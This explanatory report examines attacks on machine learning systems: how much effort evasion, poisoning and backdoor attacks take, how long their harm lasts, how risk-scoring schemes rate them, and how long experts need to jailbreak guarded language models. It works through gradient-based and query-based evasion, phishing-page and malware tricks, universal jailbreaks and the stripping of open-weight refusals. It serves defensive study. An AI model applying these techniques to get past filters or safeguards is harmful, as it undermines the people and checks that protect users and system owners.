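# Attacks on machine learning systems: how much effort they take and how long their harm lasts

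## What do effort and persistence mean for an attack on a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect many thousands of emails that people have already marked as spam or as wanted mail. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the filter's answers match those marks as often as possible. The developers then use the finished model on new, unmarked mail. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same general way but in more stages. Pretraining is the first training on a large body of text, and post-training covers the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can act through other software.

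*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, cites work from 2004 on messages that evade a simple statistical spam filter and work from 2008 on corrupting the mail from which a filter learns. Disguising a message takes little more than an email account and leaves the filter unchanged. Corrupting the training mail requires access to that mail, but the filter then keeps misfiling messages without further work by the spammer.

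Attacker effort is the specialised knowledge, information about the target, access, time, money and computing power that an attack requires. Persistence is how long the harm lasts after the attacker stops, and how hard it is to undo.

### Where an attacker can get in

Training data are the earliest point of entry. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If a spam filter learns from a "report spam" button, someone who opens a few hundred accounts and reports a rival shop's newsletters is poisoning it. A subtler version plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoored filter might sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. The behaviour has to be planted during training and the trigger presented later,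 which is why Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

The finished model is a file, so anyone who can edit that file or the code that produces it can change the filter without altering any emails.

Anyone who can send email can supply inputs to a spam filter in use. An evasion attack is an input altered so that an already trained model handles it wrongly. For example, a spammer might misspell telltale words or move them into a picture. For language models, the best-known counterpart is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block.

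An attacker can also build a working copy of the filter by sending it many messages and recording its answers. The attacker can use the same answers for membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record, such as a private email, was in its training data.

Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system behaves as the attacker intended. If 60 of 100 doctored messages reach the inbox, the rate is 60%. The rate does not measure how much effort the doctoring took or how long the harm lasts.

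### What goes into effort

Research papers mostly classify attackers by how much information they have about the target model. An attacker with white-box access can see all of the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In grey-box cases, which lie in between, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. An attacker who cannot inspect the target can build or obtain a substitute, called a surrogate model. For example, a spammer might train a spam filter on public mail, find messages that fool it, and send those to the real filter. This often works, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task.

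An attacker with less information may need more skill. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the model's answer. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, uses that calculation to change the input in a single step. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the same effects from the system's answers. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can change the input slightly and measure how the score shifts. If it returns only a verdict, such as "spam" or "not spam", the attacker has to trace the boundary between the two one query at a time. These methods are harder to devise, and they require queries, which take time and may attract notice.

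Some black-box attacks take very little skill. Vassilev and colleagues report a case study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without running any optimisation.

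An insider may need no technical skill. A clerk who labels mail for the filter can mark one sender's messages as wanted, day after day, without knowing anything about machine learning. The clerk already has access, while an outsider would have to break in to get it, which takes conventional hacking skill.

Money and computing power matter largely because they can substitute for other components of effort. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, group skill and equipment together on a scale from recreational attackers with limited resources, through activists and organised crime, to state-sponsored groups with almost no limits. They put the time and effort of crafting an attack in a separate category. A rich group can hire expertise, bribe a clerk, or rent machines to train a better surrogate. Effort therefore has several components,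 and any single number for it assumes some exchange rate between them.

### Where the harm is lodged

Persistence depends first on where the harm ends up. From the easiest to reverse to the hardest, roughly:

1. One output. A fraudulent message reaches one inbox. The filter has not changed, and the next fraud needs another message. The person who believed the message may of course be poorer for years, but that loss lies outside the system.
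2. A stored memory or document. Many assistants look things up in a collection of documents before they answer, or keep notes from one conversation to the next. A false or booby-trapped entry goes on affecting answers until someone removes it, although the model's weights are untouched.
3. The model's weights. After training on poisoned data there is no single item to delete. The effect is mixed into the same numbers that make the filter useful, and it reaches everyone who uses the model.
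4. Copies and descendants. Organisations often take a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own purpose. A repair to the original does nothing for the versions already in other hands.
5. Disclosed information. If an outsider has extracted a private email from the model, no change to the model brings it back.

How long a harm lasts is different from how hard it is to undo. A planted document can mislead an assistant for years if nobody notices it, yet take a second to delete. The owner of a poisoned filter could never remove the damage from its weights by hand, but the harm may last only a day if the owner retrains from scratch every night and the planted emails have dropped out of the data. A leaked one-time password cannot be taken back, but it is worthless within minutes. Duration depends mostly on whether anyone notices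 the harm and on the owner's maintenance routine, while difficulty of reversal depends on whether there is something identifiable to remove and on who holds it.

A weakness that stays open is also not a persistent harm. If the same disguise gets past the filter for a year, the spammer can do new damage every day, but only by continuing to send spam. Backdoors are harder to classify because the planted behaviour outlasts the attacker's work but does nothing until somebody presents the trigger. It seems right to count it as persistent, since the owner has to remove it whether or not the attacker comes back.

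Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The examples to remove, such as 500 planted emails that the filter's owner discovers, are called the forget set. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one retrained without them. Approximate unlearning seeks the same result with updates that take less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that result and can leave the effects of the poison in place.

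### How existing schemes score attacks

None of the three schemes below scores persistence. All of them cover effort, though only parts of it.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks but does not score them. It sorts them by the type of system (predictive, like a spam filter, or generative, like a chatbot), the stage of the system's life when the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals for predictive systems are to break availability, to violate integrity (make the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker) and to compromise privacy. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions on harmful uses. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control over the training data, the model, the live inputs or the source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label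 limit", which records whether the attacker can also choose the labels on planted examples. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box.

The taxonomy covers access and information well, but it has no headings for expertise, time, money or computing. It doesn't cover persistence either, because the stage of an attack records when the attacker acts but not when the effects end. The taxonomy is based on a literature review and conversations with experts. As a vocabulary, it makes no testable predictions, so its validation depends on whether people find it usable. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) says the taxonomy's categories overlap in ways that can obscure its practical value, and sorts attacks by technical method instead. *SoK* (2026), which classifies prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads), excludes the attacker's goal and access to the model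 from its scheme.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents a numerical severity score for attacks, modelled on the scores that security teams already use for software flaws. The score has four top-level parts: the attacker model (what access and knowledge the attack requires), the attack's complexity, its impact and its performance. Eight experts in security and machine learning compared the attributes in pairs, typically judging on a nine-level scale which of two capabilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much. A standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, turned these comparisons into weights. Requirements that are hard to meet lower an attack's score, while impact and success raise it.

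Because the attacker model carried the most weight, a high score largely reflects low effort. The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain, and rated knowledge of data or models easier to get than access to them. Evasion by an attacker who sees only the filter's decisions scored 7.9, and copying a model through queries scored 8.0. Forms of poisoning scored between 5.6 and 6.8. Bitton and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the need for write access to the training set, and note that poisoning ranks low despite its impact.

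The validation checked whether the eight experts agreed. Each expert had to reach a set level of internal consistency, revising answers if necessary, and agreement among the eight came to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong. This is decent evidence that specialists share a view of what is difficult, but no evidence that the scores match what attackers go on to do. The scheme's "temporal and environmental" metrics describe the particular deployment and implementation, for example whether the owner tries out new models on part of the live traffic. Despite their name, they don't measure how long damage lasts.

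In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) had the system's owner make the judgement instead of a panel. The owner picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eighteen concern feasibility: how easily this attacker could alter training data or labels, what feedback the model returns, how easily the attacker could collect similar data for a surrogate model, and how often the owner retrains. Eleven concern the severity of possible consequences, and four describe the system itself.

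For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores of the relevant feasibility factors, puts the product on a logarithmic scale and normalises it to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies by a success rate drawn from published experiments on similar systems. This gives a likelihood L for digital and for physical versions of the attack, and the two combine as

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).

The risk score is 10 × L × I, capped at 10, where I is impact. Shapira and colleagues say that I rises with the number and severity of the consequences. But their printed formula multiplies terms of the form "one minus severity", which would make I fall, so a "one minus" is presumably missing from the front. Separate rules give impossible attacks a score of zero. For example, an attack that relies on confidence scores gets zero if the system never reveals any.

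FRAME's validation covered six working systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks customer reviews on a shopping site. People who work on each system said whether they agreed with its top five threats, and three specialists jointly rated the rankings, giving them an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. But the specialists gave their ratings after reading FRAME's output, which is an easier test than having them rank the threats first and comparing the lists. The success rates are also somewhat noisy, because a language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

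Two of FRAME's questions bear directly on persistence: how often the owner retrains the model, and whether retraining starts from scratch or continues from the existing model. The answers count only towards the feasibility of an attack. But the owners of the review-ranking model also considered persistence when judging how serious an attack would be. They rated attacks that slow the system down as less serious because users or administrators would probably notice and deal with them quickly. FRAME can record this judgement about duration only as a lower impact.

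The closest Breier and colleagues come to a persistence factor is a footnote that distinguishes an attack's immediate impact from its longer-term cost, which includes lost customers, lawsuits and regulatory fines. These are costs to the business, and they may continue long after engineers have repaired the model, or never arise even though the model stays corrupt.

### One evasion attack and one poisoning attack

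Bitton and colleagues work through an evasion attack and a poisoning attack on an imaginary company network. We can treat the model in their example as a spam filter. A training server builds a new version every hour from a central data store. In the evasion attack, the attacker poses as an ordinary client, submits messages, sees only the verdicts, and adjusts a message until it passes. In the poisoning attack, the attacker breaks into the company's web server, uses it to reach the data store, exploits a second software flaw there, and plants training examples crafted with the help of a surrogate model.

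| | Evasion through queries | Poisoning through the data store |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A query-based search method | Conventional hacking, plus crafting examples on a surrogate |
| Information | What the filter is for | The same, plus mail resembling the training data |
| Access | A client account that returns verdicts | Limited write access to training mail and labels, and some queries |
| Time, money, computing | Many queries, little computing | Two break-ins, training a surrogate, up to an hour's wait for retraining |
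| Where the harm sits | One delivered message | The stored examples, and every model trained on them |
| Duration once the attacker stops | Ends with that message | Until the owner removes the examples and retrains |
| Reversal | Delete the message | Find the examples, remove them, retrain, replace any copies |

The risk figure multiplies the likelihood of each step by the impact. For evasion that is 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.20. For poisoning it is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.10, so the advice is to deal with evasion first even though poisoning has twice the impact value. This ranking depends on using 0.35 for an attack with low performance. The formula printed earlier in the paper assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low. That looks like a slip, since the worked example makes more sense, but following the formula would give about 0.20 for both paths.

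The poisoning attack depends on hourly retraining to get the planted examples into a model, and every new version learns from them again as long as they stay in the store. Once the owner removes them, the same schedule replaces the corrupted model within the hour, provided that training starts from scratch. The risk figure is the same whether the owner cleans up after an hour or a year. If each figure were multiplied by the duration of the harm, poisoning would score higher than evasion once its harm lasted more than twice as long. This calculation is crude, and a spammer who repeats the evasion every day raises evasion's total again, but only while the spammer keeps doing so.

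## How much must an attacker know to fool a model already in use?

An evasion attack needs a new altered input each time it causes harm. The work needed to make that input depends largely on whether the attacker has the model's weights, a surrogate model or only the system's answers. Researchers have studied all three situations in detail, mostly on images, but the attackers whom security companies catch seem to use simpler methods.

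### Calculating the change from the weights

Imagine a spam filter that reduces each message to two numbers between 0 and 1. The number x₁ measures how much of the wording is typical of spam, and x₂ how much is typical of ordinary mail. The filter computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. A message with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it.

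The spammer wants a score below zero without rewriting the message too much, and so sets a limit, ε, on how far either number may move. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, give the formula of the fast gradient sign method for the altered input x\* as

x\* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, a measure of error that training tries to lower by adjusting the model's weights, θ. The correct answer, here "spam", is y. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down, and each feature then moves by the full ε in that direction.

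The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier is J = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a spam message, and its gradient at this message is about (−1.13, +0.76). The signs show that less spam wording and more ordinary wording both raise the loss. Moving both features by ε in these directions lowers the score by (3 + 2)ε, so any ε above 0.1 is enough to make the score negative. With ε = 0.12, the message moves to (0.48, 0.52), the score becomes 1.44 − 1.04 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the filter lets the message through.

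Someone without the weights could make changes of the same size and fail to fool the model. For example, lowering both numbers by 0.12 only brings the score down to 0.38. Only one of the four combinations of raising and lowering the two numbers works. Knowing the direction matters more as the number of features grows, because changing every feature by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift.

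One step is enough to fool this filter because its gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient's direction changes with the input, so stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

The result is a pair of numbers, and the spammer still has to write an email that has those values and sells something. Malware is more tightly constrained, because the altered program must still run and do its damage. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thinks this practical work takes more effort than the optimisation. In a Twitter exchange reprinted in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), he wrote that the main work is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark.

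Attackers can get a model's internals by stealing them or by buying a product that contains them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, reviews a case in which outsiders took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found a list of harmless files that it used to avoid false alarms. When they copied strings of text from that list into malicious files, the product passed the files as safe. They reported the weakness to the company. Adding those strings is much like raising x₂ in the spam example. Raff and colleagues point out that people fighting spam had described the same trick, adding "good words", in 2005.

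### Fooling a stand-in first

Alecci and colleagues ran into the difficulties of using surrogate models when they tried to test large technology companies' AI services through public interfaces. They did not know what data a company had trained on, in what proportions, or what architecture (network layout) it had used. So they set out to measure how much wrong guesses about these details weaken an attack.

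They collected photographs for three two-way tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), once through Google and once through Bing. They then trained 72 models, one for every combination of task, search engine, class ratio (from 50/50 to 20/80) and architecture (AlexNet, ResNet or VGG). Each model served both as a surrogate and as a target for the others on the same task. They ran almost 13,000 tests, using seven computed attacks and six simple image edits that require no model.

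Architecture mattered most. The computed attacks did much better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if the photographs had come from different search engines. When the architectures differed, the attacks came close to failing. The limit on distortion was also generous, since an altered image needed an average similarity of only 0.4 to the original, on an index where 1 means identical. A version of the gradient sign method designed specifically for transfer performed best. On the men-or-women task, its success rate approached 100% in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions.

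It is less clear how much an attack weakens when the surrogate and the target learn from different data sources. Alecci and colleagues compare surrogates trained on Bing photographs attacking Google-trained models with the reverse, so both sides of the comparison involve a mismatch. On the men-or-women task, the attacks on Google-trained models did better, perhaps because those models were less accurate. Class ratios had a stronger effect. When a target had learned from a 20/80 mix, the best attack could reliably disguise the rarer class as the more common one, but disguising the more common class as the rarer one was extremely hard. This is bad news for malware detection, where malicious files are usually the rarer class.

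Attacks also transferred poorly to models that were nearly perfect at their task and well to models that struggled with it. The image edits, such as blurring, adding noise or placing a black square over part of the picture, did surprisingly well. In comparisons of individual attacks, they beat the computed methods in 79, 81 and 101 out of 336 cases on the three tasks, mostly where the surrogate had the wrong architecture. The black square worked best, but it also altered the pictures most.

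These are small tasks on old architectures, and Alecci and colleagues call their own tasks toy-like. Raff and colleagues cite 2021 experiments, which Raff co-authored, that found a similar pattern. Attacks with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full knowledge. But an attacker can often guess the architecture, which mattered most here, because many companies start from the same few public models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry, and 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties.

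### Learning from the answers alone

An attacker who cannot see inside the spam filter can still recover its gradient if the filter returns a score. The original message scores 0.5. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 gives 0.47, and raising x₂ by 0.01 instead gives 0.48. The spammer learns from these three queries that the weights are 3 and −2, and can use them to write a fourth message that gets through.

The same procedure would take 270,001 queries for the colour image, so practical attacks use shortcuts. The Square attack, one of the seven that Alecci and colleagues ran, tries random changes and uses the scores to decide which to keep.

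If the filter returns only a verdict, the spammer can start from an ordinary message that it accepts, say (0.1, 0.9), and try the point halfway between that and the spam. If the filter accepts the halfway message, the spammer next tries a point closer to the spam, and if not, one further away. After five queries, the spammer reaches about (0.49, 0.51), just on the accepted side. This example is easier than most because the straight line between the two messages happens to run in the best direction. Usually the spammer uses most of the queries to find a better direction.

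All of this assumes that the answers come back promptly and mean the same thing each time.

### What attackers meet in practice

Facebook's defences against spam give an attacker few such answers. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company Meta, describe four layers that a spam post has to pass:

- Automation: is a script doing this? This layer blocks attempts to query the system many times in a short period.
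- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
- Activity: does the account behave like a person? A single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post a lot, and that looks unusual.
- Application: does the post itself break the rules? Deep-learning models that recognise nudity or hate speech work here, and these are the models that researchers typically attack.

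A spammer who fails usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. A separate component chooses the response, which may be a ban, a removed post, a puzzle to solve or no immediate action. The same post can get different responses at different times. Under these conditions, the binary search described above would fail almost at once.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users could get past the activity checks, though the content checks may still catch the post. They expect few people to go to that much trouble for so little return. Their description of the system is an insider's account and includes no figures for how many attacks get through.

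The NIST taxonomy cites a study of a commercial phishing detector, also by Apruzzese and colleagues. To see the detector's verdict on a phishing page, an attacker had to subscribe to the security product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and, for the 40 most imitated websites, passed 9,174 that it was unsure about to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages until they had 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The ones they discarded were simply unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

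Of the 100 pages, 25 had the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images and 16 left out the name. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in images, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think the attackers probably didn't use gradients, but say they can't be certain, because nobody can reliably tell a computed change from a lucky guess without asking the attacker.

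The study could have missed the most successful attacks, because the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was unsure. They would not have seen a page that an attack had led the detector to confidently judge harmless. They also selected pages by eye, and gradient methods can make changes too small to see. So the study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

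### A contest that counted queries

A public contest in 2021 shows that counting queries, as researchers often do, can be a misleading way to measure the effort a black-box attack takes. The organisers gave contestants 42 days to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a page fooled a detector if that probability was below 0.1. Ties went to the contestant who had made the fewest queries.

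Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages:

| Final place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two scientists from the security company Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The two-person Kaspersky team used the fewest queries but finished last, taking 42 days, while the lone contestant took 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, although 84 person-days is seven times 12. These are calendar days, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked.

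The pair made 288 fewer queries than the lone contestant but spent up to 72 more person-days. By a rough calculation, the extra work was worthwhile only if avoiding one query was worth a quarter of a person-day, or two hours' work. If the pair did nothing before their first submission on day 31, which Apruzzese and colleagues doubt, the extra work falls to about 20 minutes per query. Outside a contest, few queries are worth that much work to avoid.

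A low query count may therefore mean that people put in work that the count leaves out. Submitting all ten pages to seven detectors took 70 queries, so a total of 320 left little room for experiment. The pair relied on sophisticated changes to the pages' code, which required detailed knowledge of how browsers display it. They could also see on the public leaderboard, from day 12, that 608 queries were enough. Apruzzese and colleagues think that without this information, both leading teams would probably have used more queries.

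An attack that makes many queries can still take little human effort, as was probably true for the team with 9,982 queries, which seems to have automated its attack. The winners said they had first considered a similar method, copying the detectors through many queries. They dropped it because the rules rewarded using fewer queries, a reason that doesn't apply to a criminal who faces no limit.

In a 2020 malware contest, knowledge of the field again helped attackers more than mathematics did. Contestants first built detectors and then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program, a technique they described as known and simple.

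### The access that companies allow

Both contests gave the attackers a clear score for every attempt. To find out how common such access is, Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 practitioners, between April and July 2023, what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described conditions that would allow a white-box evasion attack, in which outsiders can reach both the model and its inputs, while 34.6% described conditions that would allow a black-box one. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer or guesswork.

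Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies permit with the number that published attacks need, using an existing review of 11 black-box methods.

| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
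| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any company sets its limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues see this as a mismatch between research and practice and recommend work on attacks that need fewer than 100. The mismatch is real but easy to overstate, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. The last three ranges together make up about 24% of the sample. Attacks that need fewer than 100 queries would raise that share to 44% at most, since some companies in the lowest range may allow only one or two. Grosse and colleagues also note that adding a limit is easy, so owners can change these numbers quickly.

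The laboratory and the workplace differ in other ways too. Just over half of the practitioners work with inputs of 1,000 features or fewer. The arithmetic of the two-feature filter suggests that attackers then have to make larger, more visible changes, because they have fewer small ones to add together. Close to 38% of practitioners rely on a subject expert, and an attacker might need similar expertise to make a change that looks plausible. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning security from four leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% tested their methods on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system.

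The survey probably understates what attackers can do. Grosse and colleagues counted clients as insiders, along with employees, so the figures for outsiders exclude criminals who become customers. The survey also relies on practitioners, mostly from Europe and North America, who can report only the routes they know about.

### Are such attacks likely enough to matter?

Raff and colleagues argued in 2025 that most organisations do not need robust models, which are specially trained to withstand altered inputs. They consider black-box and grey-box evasion realistic and white-box evasion impractical for the average company, but argue that an attacker usually has an easier way to the same end. For example, someone with enough access to tamper with a patient's scan so that a model misreads it could change the diagnosis by editing the medical record. Malware authors can buy packing tools that scramble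 a program's contents, so they don't need to compute the alterations themselves.

Where an attack on the model makes sense, they would rather put obstacles around the model, such as credit card sign-up, extra rules written by people or random checks of its answers. They also recommend retraining often enough that a trick soon stops working. If that succeeds, the attacker has to find a new one every few months. Berlin was even more optimistic, and bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

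Hardening a model against attacks is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p, where A is the model's accuracy before hardening and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. This assumes that every attack succeeds against an ordinary model, that all errors do equal harm whoever causes them, and that hardening adds nothing to the cost of training. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, and hardening often lowers accuracy by more than that.

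As Raff and colleagues recognise, the result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. A borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss under the same equation is 8.7 points, and at a hundred times it is almost 48. The values of p in their comparison of attack types are also their own judgement, based on the literature and their experience, rather than measurements.

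Raff and colleagues' review of eight supposedly real cases partly supports their argument. Several were demonstrations by researchers that few criminals would have a reason to copy, such as a printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition but draws attention to its wearer. In another case, however, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government face-recognition system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues answer that fingerprints or registration in person would have prevented most of this. They may well be right, but that is a reason not to use face recognition there at all, and it hardly shows that attacks on models are unlikely.

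The main reply to them is that a lack of recorded attacks may reflect poor detection. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low numbers could mean that few attacks happen, that victims do not notice them, or that companies do not report them. On the poster for their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may be computing gradients, and that nobody can yet prove it. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use, which fits the suspicion that many companies don't know.

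But poor detection cannot be the whole explanation. The phishing pages are evidence that blurring a logo sometimes works, and criminals who can get through that way have little reason to try anything harder. The argument from poor detection is strongest for attackers with a valuable target and a good reason to stay hidden, who are also the least likely to appear in a database.

Another reply is that published tools spread expertise, so someone who could not derive the gradient formula can still run it. All seven computed attacks in the experiments by Alecci and colleagues came ready-made from a free software library, and the whole study ran on one desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card. But the library did not provide the data, so they had to gather about 14,000 photographs for each dataset and check them by hand. A real attacker would also have to guess the target's architecture,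 which Alecci and colleagues knew because they had trained the targets themselves. If Berlin is right about where most of the effort goes, free tools have mostly removed work that was already easy.

But knowledge of a particular field also spreads once somebody writes it down. The Kaspersky pair and the lone contestant both published their methods after the phishing contest, so the next person who wants to disguise a phishing page can start from those methods instead of spending days or weeks on the problem. The contests and surveys discussed here also date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents could carry out much of the trial and error, so they may overstate the human labour an attack takes now.

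As exceptions to their own advice, Raff and colleagues recommend robust models as part of the defence for banks, for governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They expect that as other organisations close off the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort, so they want robustness in every company's long-term plan.

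## Are safeguards and AI tools making attacks harder or easier for non-experts?

Experts now need hours, rather than minutes, to jailbreak the most heavily guarded language models. Over the same period, researchers have built AI agents that run other attacks on machine learning systems for people with no relevant training. The first trend is mostly measured in hours of expert work and the second in dollars, so the two are hard to compare directly.

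### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its red team, staff who act as attackers, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. A jailbreak counts only if it produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

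AISI compared two leading AI systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI links the improvement to extra layers of protection, including new kinds of safety training, separate models that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for jailbreaks that testers report.

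Two unnamed systems, possibly from different companies, are weak evidence of a trend. Models of about the same age also differ widely. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave rough times for these models in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
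| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

If different companies made the two systems in the first row, part of the 40-fold rise may reflect a difference between companies rather than progress over time. The second row shows how narrow the protection can be. Companies design some monitoring models to catch only one category of request, and AISI suggests that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block without also blocking ordinary customers.

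Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring model, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognise manipulation and refuse. AISI compared the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, and found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31). A straight-line relationship with capability therefore accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

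AISI and Davies conclude that resistance depends mainly on how much work companies put into it. The second row of the table supports this better than the low R², which shows only that capability explains little of the variation in resistance. In that row, a single model took 30 times longer to break in the category where its developer had concentrated the defences, although its capability was the same throughout.

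### What the hours leave out

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team had been attacking leading models for two years, in partnership with the companies that make them. The testers also use a custom program that sends a model thousands of automated prompts, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report. The seven hours exclude the years of practice and, presumably, the time spent writing such tools. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

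The time an attack takes also depends on what other people have already found. The expert who needed 10 minutes used a vulnerability that was already public, while the expert who needed seven hours had to develop a new attack. So the 40-fold figure compares reusing an attack with discovering one. The increase is still a sign of progress because the second system required a new attack, but it doesn't measure how long that attack would take someone who had read about it.

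If reusing the seven-hour attack also took 10 minutes and 100 people used it, the work would average 7 hours ÷ 100 + 10 minutes, or about 14 minutes each. The first attacker would do nearly all the work of discovery, and the others would build on it, just as later phishers can start from the methods that the contest winners published. Once the model's owner repairs the flaw, everyone needs a new attack. The hours that experts report are therefore most informative about models whose owners can find and repair jailbreaks before many people share them.

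Developers can repair a model quickly when they host it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government acted to restrict it because of a jailbreak for hacking. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic addressed the jailbreak and restored access worldwide on July 1, about three weeks after the release.

The hours also cover only the time until the model complies. AISI warns that compliance does not necessarily mean risk, because the answer may be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use.

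### Figures from 2026

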